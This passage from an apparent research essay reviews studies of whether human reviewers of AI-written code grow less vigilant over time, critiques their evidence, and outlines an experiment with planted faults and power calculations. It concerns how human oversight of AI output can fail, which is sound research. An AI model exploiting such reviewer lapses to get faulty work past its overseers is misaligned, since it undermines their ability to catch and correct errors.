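| Reviews that approved the change, first and second halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved the change, first and last tenths | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes, first and last tenths | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines per review, first and last tenths | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median delay before a review, early and late periods | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

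The two rows for approval describe the same gradual rise, which looks larger between the first and last tenths because they are further apart. The paper also gives 11.2% and 5.6% as the rates of requests for changes in the early and late halves, but this seems to be a mistake, because averaging its figures for the tenths gives about 9% and 7%.

Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change. Most of the evidence comes from people who reviewed GitHub Copilot's work. Their approval rate rose by about 9 percentage points. The estimates for the other three agents were smaller and consistent with no change.

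Yu and colleagues also collected reviews of human-written code from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved human-written code 37.8% of the time and AI-written code 30.7% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written code had fallen to 29.1%, while the rate for AI-written code had risen to about 10 points above that. If reviewers had become more lenient in general, both rates should have risen. However, these figures are monthly averages, and only 26 people reviewed enough AI-written code in both periods to compare the same reviewers over time.

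Many reviews contain only comments, so the approval rate can be about a third even if reviewers reject few changes. In the first tenth, about 61% of reviews neither approved the change nor asked for another version. GitHub records a separate review each time someone submits a batch of comments, so one change can have several. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33% for that change. If the next change needs only one round of comments before approval, the rate is 50%, even though the reviewer's standards are the same.

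### Trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserved more trust, they may have had too much to review, or they may have become habituated and started to approve by reflex. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload.

Yu and colleagues' main argument is that people who became more approving also wrote fewer comments (ρ = −0.56), whereas reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely as before. But the number of comments is a poor measure of inspection, because a sound change needs fewer comments however closely reviewers read it.

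The rise in approvals could account for most of the fall in comments. If approvals never contained a comment and other reviews averaged 1.40 comments throughout, the larger share of approvals would by itself lower the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is almost the whole fall. Approvals presumably contain some comments, so the real contribution is smaller, and a link between approvals and comments would be expected under any of the three explanations.

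Trust may have been justified, because all four agents received updates during 2025. Yu and colleagues tried to separate the reviewer's experience from the date, and found that approval rose with experience but hardly changed with the date. This is weak evidence, because each person's experience increases as time passes, just as the number of cases did in the parole courts. Experience can also improve the code itself. If the reviewers set the agents' tasks, they may have learned to give clearer instructions.

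The longer delays are consistent with a growing backlog. Each delay runs from the opening of a pull request to its review, and most of that time is probably spent waiting, so the delays don't show how long anyone spent reading. Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between delay and approval, which is some evidence against the idea that busy reviewers approved more to clear their queues.

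Habituation remains possible, but half of the reviewers had 17 or fewer reviews, which is not many exposures for a response to fade over. The 52 people with at least 50 reviews would provide a better test, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

There are also too few reviews to show fatigue within a session. Seventeen reviews spread over the whole period would be one every 12 days. To study time on task, a researcher would need to know which reviews a person did one after another and when they took breaks.

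Above all, nobody knows how many faults the reviewers missed. If the agents had improved enough, reviewers would have been right to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this, but still suggest that teams rotate reviewers and check long runs of approvals. Checking those runs would show whether faults had got through. Rotation is riskier, because it hands reviews to people who don't know the code.

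A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habituation. They applied four measures to 10,104 comments from the same reviews: two of vocabulary variety, one of how often comments mentioned specific pieces of code, and one of whether comments asked a question or suggested an action. None of the measures declined with experience, and the average comment stayed at about 17.5 words.

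Reviewers commented less often, but their comments were no less detailed. This may suggest that they were finding fewer problems rather than approving by reflex, which might be expected to make their comments vaguer too. But skilled reviewers might stop looking closely and still write clear comments about whatever they happened to see, so the result doesn't show which explanation is right.

The follow-up did find that each reviewer's later comments differed in wording or subject from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but this may only mean that the code had changed. It also describes the approval rate for human-written code as having no clear trend, whereas the first paper reported a fall. Either would be evidence against reviewers becoming more lenient in general, though a flat rate is weaker evidence than a falling one.

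Some AI-written code gets little scrutiny from the start. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted pull requests closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects in AI research and development, where people reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for changes that did show signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the difference, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. The average review rate can therefore fall because different people are submitting code, even if no reviewer behaves differently.

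### A company that doubled its output

The effect of a backlog is easier to see inside a single company. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of changes each engineer completed. Their data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

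The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21% of all changes, down from 39%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention, and the extra changes got little of it. By these figures, people commented on about two-thirds more changes in total, because 21% of the tripled volume is more than 39% of the original, but the average change got less scrutiny.

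He and colleagues compared AI-written changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. After the June target, the AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments, whereas habituation to AI-written code in particular should have led to fewer. People were no less likely to review the AI-written changes, which also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

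This fits a backlog better than habituation, but the comparison has weaknesses. The company decided which changes to label as AI-written, and may have chosen safer or more complicated ones. The 9% is also an average over the period after the target, so it could hide a decline in comments on AI-written code during those months.

He and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, declined slightly as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. These figures make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

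Revert rates reveal much less about how many faults reviewers missed. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a serious problem, and they may fix a smaller one in a later update. He and colleagues note that revert rates miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain, and that a rapid increase in new changes can hold the rate down. Automated reviewers may also have caught some of the faults that people no longer looked for. With so much changing at once, a flat revert rate can't show whether human reviewers were finding a smaller share of the faults in the code they read.

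## An experiment that would settle the question

To test whether reviewers get worse during a session, a researcher would need skilled reviewers, a long session and faults planted at known positions. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a study that combines all three, although some studies have come close.

### The closest studies so far

The closest existing study is the controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which 36 people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks missed. Participants caught and fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults in the first round of tasks (28%) and 18 of 35 in the second (51%).

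This improvement doesn't show the effect of time on task, because participants saw their first-round results before starting the second round and had more practice by then.

Another result suggests that scrutiny can fade quickly. In some tasks the checks visibly failed, which alerted participants to a problem. They caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the fault came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so the difference needs replication.

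*The Paradox of Perfection* (Zhong, Yayla and Liang, CognoCon 2026, Kennesaw State University) proposes having 200 people detect simulated phishing messages with help from an AI system. The experiment would test for automation complacency by measuring whether a long streak of correct AI answers makes people worse at noticing a wrong one. The paper reports no results. A longer streak also takes more time, so the researchers would have to vary streak length and time separately to learn anything about time on task.

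*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied how common errors were, but its reviewers were AI systems, so it is not direct evidence about people. In 540 sessions, a Claude model checked financial drafts that contained one wrong figure or none. It checked more figures when the researchers truthfully told it that errors were more common. Each session started afresh, so the experiment could not show an effect of time on task.

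### The review sessions

Suppose professional programmers each review 60 short AI-written code changes in two hours. Some changes contain one deliberately planted fault. Half of these faults are obvious, such as a function that returns before it saves anything. The others are conceptual, such as a design that loses data when two people save at once. A version for mathematicians could use short proofs, with algebra slips as the obvious faults and missing conditions as the conceptual ones.

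The researcher would control four things:

- **Position.** A computer places the faults at random, so each one comes early for some reviewers and late for others. Otherwise a few hard faults near the end could look like a decline. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the share of people who caught the hidden fault ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.
- **Pace.** Half of the reviewers set their own pace. The others see each change for a fixed time, equal to their own average in a practice session, before it disappears.
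- **Prevalence.** Faults appear in either 2% or 20% of the changes. Reviewers practise at the same rate beforehand, so that they don't change their criterion during the session as they learn how common faults are.
- **Break.** Half of the reviewers rest for ten minutes after the first hour, and the others work straight through.

Experts would have to check the material first. AI-written changes may contain faults that nobody planted, and a reviewer who correctly flagged one would be scored as raising a false alarm. The experts should also drop any planted fault that some of them don't accept as a fault once they have seen it.

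A detection counts only if the reviewer marks the place and explains what is wrong. The researcher also records false alarms and the time spent on each change. On another day, the reviewers look again at the faulty changes they missed, knowing that each contains a fault. If they still can't find a fault, they probably would have missed it at any point in the session. If they find it at once, they may have missed it through inattention or haste, although the hint also makes them search harder.

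On a separate day, the same people also do a classic vigilance task, with and without a break. The signals in this task should vary in strength so that the researcher can tell lapses of attention from a stricter criterion for reporting a signal.

### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Self-set pace | Forced pace | Effect of rarer faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underload | Little decline while the changes are varied | Little decline | More decline, if long runs of sound code become monotonous |
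| Resource depletion | Slower reading, more misses or both | More misses, because reviewers can't slow down | Little, if the reading is equally hard |
| Resource control | More lapses, though rereading repairs some | More misses, because reviewers can't reread | More decline, if people relax because they find nothing |
| Opportunity cost | Less time on each change, and more misses | Minds wander, because reviewers can't finish early | More decline, if finding faults is part of the reward |

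Reading time should be especially useful for choosing between explanations. If reviewers set their own pace, depleted ones should slow down to stay accurate, while those who would rather be doing something else should speed up. The break is less useful, since most explanations predict that it helps. An unexpected bonus for faults found in the last half-hour would be a better test of the opportunity cost explanation, which predicts that reviewers would quickly improve.

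The obvious faults help measure attention, because an attentive reviewer should catch nearly all of them. If reviewers start missing obvious faults late in the session, they have probably begun to lapse or skim.

### Results that would count against transfer

The weakest claim is that detection falls at all during a review session. It would count against this claim if reviewers caught very nearly the same share of faults late in the session as early, at both fault rates, without taking longer to read. The researcher should decide in advance the largest difference that counts as close, perhaps five percentage points. If detection fell only at the forced pace, the claim would hold only for reviewers who don't control their own time.

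The claim that reviewers follow the same curve would be false if their performance held steady for an hour and then declined, or if it fell by far more or less than ten points. The experiment needs enough faults in the first 15 minutes to test this, since the usual decline comes early.

If a break restored people's performance on the watch but not in review, that would be evidence against a shared cause. It would also be evidence against one if people who declined more on the watch were no more likely to decline in review. This second comparison is difficult because, with three obvious faults in each hour, one reviewer's measured decline is mostly noise.

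Suppose people's true declines in review have a standard deviation of 10 points, half of the variation in the watch scores reflects real differences, and the true correlation between the two declines is 0.6. The expected observed correlation would then be only about 0.13. The researcher would need about 440 people to detect it reliably, so finding no correlation among 40 reviewers would be very weak evidence that the declines are unrelated.

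### How many faults the study needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect that exists (80% power) and a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't. To compare two detection rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of faults needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to the earlier model of attention and understanding, using its declines from the first hour to the second for obvious and conceptual faults.

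| | Faults needed in each hour | Sessions needed if 20% of changes are faulty | Sessions needed if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, 90% to 76% | About 110 | 37 | 370 |
| Conceptual, 28.5% to 24% | About 1,500 | 500 | 5,000 |

The last column shows why researchers rarely study rare faults. At a 2% fault rate, a two-hour session contains about one fault, and measuring the conceptual decline would take 10,000 hours of skilled work. Comparing the first 15 minutes with the last 15 would take four times as many sessions.

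These figures treat every fault as independent evidence, but faults read by the same person are not independent. A good reviewer tends to catch most of them and a poor one tends to miss most of them, so six results from one person tell us less than one result from each of six people. When the two conditions contain different reviewers, as with and without a break, the required number of faults has to be multiplied by about

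1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of faults per reviewer and ρ is the correlation between results from the same reviewer. With six faults each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5, so 110 becomes 165 and 1,500 becomes 2,250.

A correlation of 0.1 is plausible. The totals in *Looks Fine to Me* imply that six people caught both of their hidden faults, 16 caught one and 13 caught neither. That gives a correlation of about 0.1 after allowing for the higher catch rate in the second round, though a sample of 35 is too small to estimate it precisely.

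Comparing how well the same reviewers catch early and late faults avoids part of this problem, because each person serves as their own baseline. But people also differ in how much they decline, which again raises the number of reviewers needed. Faults also differ in difficulty, so using many different faults is better than showing the same ten to 150 people.

Small studies that find no decline are therefore weak evidence. In Baum's experiment, detection of one type of fault was 17 out of 50 in the first large review and 18 out of 50 in the second, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of about 17 percentage points to a gain of about 21, even without allowing for clustering. An experiment of that size would have had roughly an 8% chance of detecting the conceptual decline in the table.

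### Queues in random order

An organisation can collect cheaper evidence by randomising the order of its reviewers' normal work and later checking which items contained faults. Items read early and late should then be equally faulty on average. The reviewers are also doing their actual jobs, so missing a fault has real consequences.

Breast screening in England has already provided a large test. Two experts read each woman's X-rays, in batches with a median of 35 women. In *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016), the screening software randomly assigned each batch to be read by the two experts in the same order or in opposite orders. If both experts got worse towards the end of a batch, opposite orders would give more women at least one fresh reader, so the pair should find more cancers.

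The trial covered almost 1.2 million women and 360 experts. Screening found cancer in 0.88% of women when the experts read a batch in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read it in the same order. The researchers had expected opposite orders to find 5 extra cancers per 10,000 women, but the 95% interval ran from 2 fewer to 4 more. This null result rules out the benefit they expected, but not a decline in longer sessions, because a batch often took less than an hour.

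In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the same records to follow experts through up to 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, which takes two hours at the median speed of 36 seconds a case. They also counted 2,046 cancers found within three years of screening, much as a software team might count faults found after release. Some of those cancers had probably grown since the X-ray, just as some faults arise from later changes.

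The experts' detection of cancer did not change significantly, but they raised fewer false alarms and worked faster. The researchers attribute this to a stricter criterion and a shorter search, without a loss of sensitivity. Because the experts chose when to stop, the longer sessions might have come from unusually fast or confident readers. However, false alarms also fell when the researchers compared sessions of similar length.

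The result is still consistent with a small decline. The researchers estimated that each additional five cases multiplied the odds of detection by 0.998, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, that is about 4% fewer cancers detected, with a range from 11% fewer to 2% more. The usual vigilance decrement, a drop of ten percentage points from a starting rate of about 80%, would be a 12.5% loss, just outside that range. The researchers contrast their result with a Norwegian study in which detection fell by 5% over 100 cases, but the two estimates are nearly the same.

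These experts set their own pace, looked for rare signals and were doing their real jobs, so they resemble code reviewers in several ways that laboratory participants don't. But they knew what cancer looks like on an X-ray, and *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, the trial protocol, calls the work "frequently intellectually unchallenging". So their results don't show what happens when people have to follow an argument.

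A software company could run a similar trial by shuffling its review queue and recording when each reviewer started, paused and finished. It would have to leave out urgent changes and changes that depend on one another. If 2% of changes contained a serious fault, and reviewers caught 60% of those faults early in a session and 50% late, the company would need about 385 faults in each half of the session to detect the difference, or 38,500 changes in all. That is about a fifth of the changes that He and colleagues collected from one company over 28 months.

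The calculation assumes that every missed fault is eventually discovered. If only half of them are, a fall in the share of faults caught from 60% to 50% will look like a fall from 75% to 67%. The company would still see a decline, provided that faults missed early and late are equally likely to be discovered, but it would underestimate the size.

### Approvals, reading times and comments

The approvals, reading times and comments that companies already record could be misleading substitutes for this experiment. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for shorter reviews and fewer disagreements with the agent as signs that a reviewer's attention is waning. By that standard, the breast-screening experts would have seemed to be losing attention. Over the first 100 cases, their reading time fell by 18% and they called back 21% fewer women for further tests, which is like approving more code,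 but their detection of cancer hardly changed.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, by contrast, participants spent longer on tasks in which they caught the hidden fault (10.8 minutes on average) than on tasks in which they missed it (5.8 minutes). But they also had to fix whatever they found, so some of the extra time came after the detection. A short review can mean that the reviewer skimmed, knew the code well or had nothing to fix.

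Comment counts are just as ambiguous, which is why Yu and colleagues could not establish whether the GitHub reviewers had become careless.

Reviewers' own impressions, such as the fatigue that developers reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), don't solve the problem either. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the hidden fault.

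Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output during normal work, which would measure detection directly. They warn that employers could use this to judge staff and that people may learn to score well without reviewing better. Because of the prevalence effect, planting many errors might also make reviewers more watchful than usual, which would inflate the measured detection rate.
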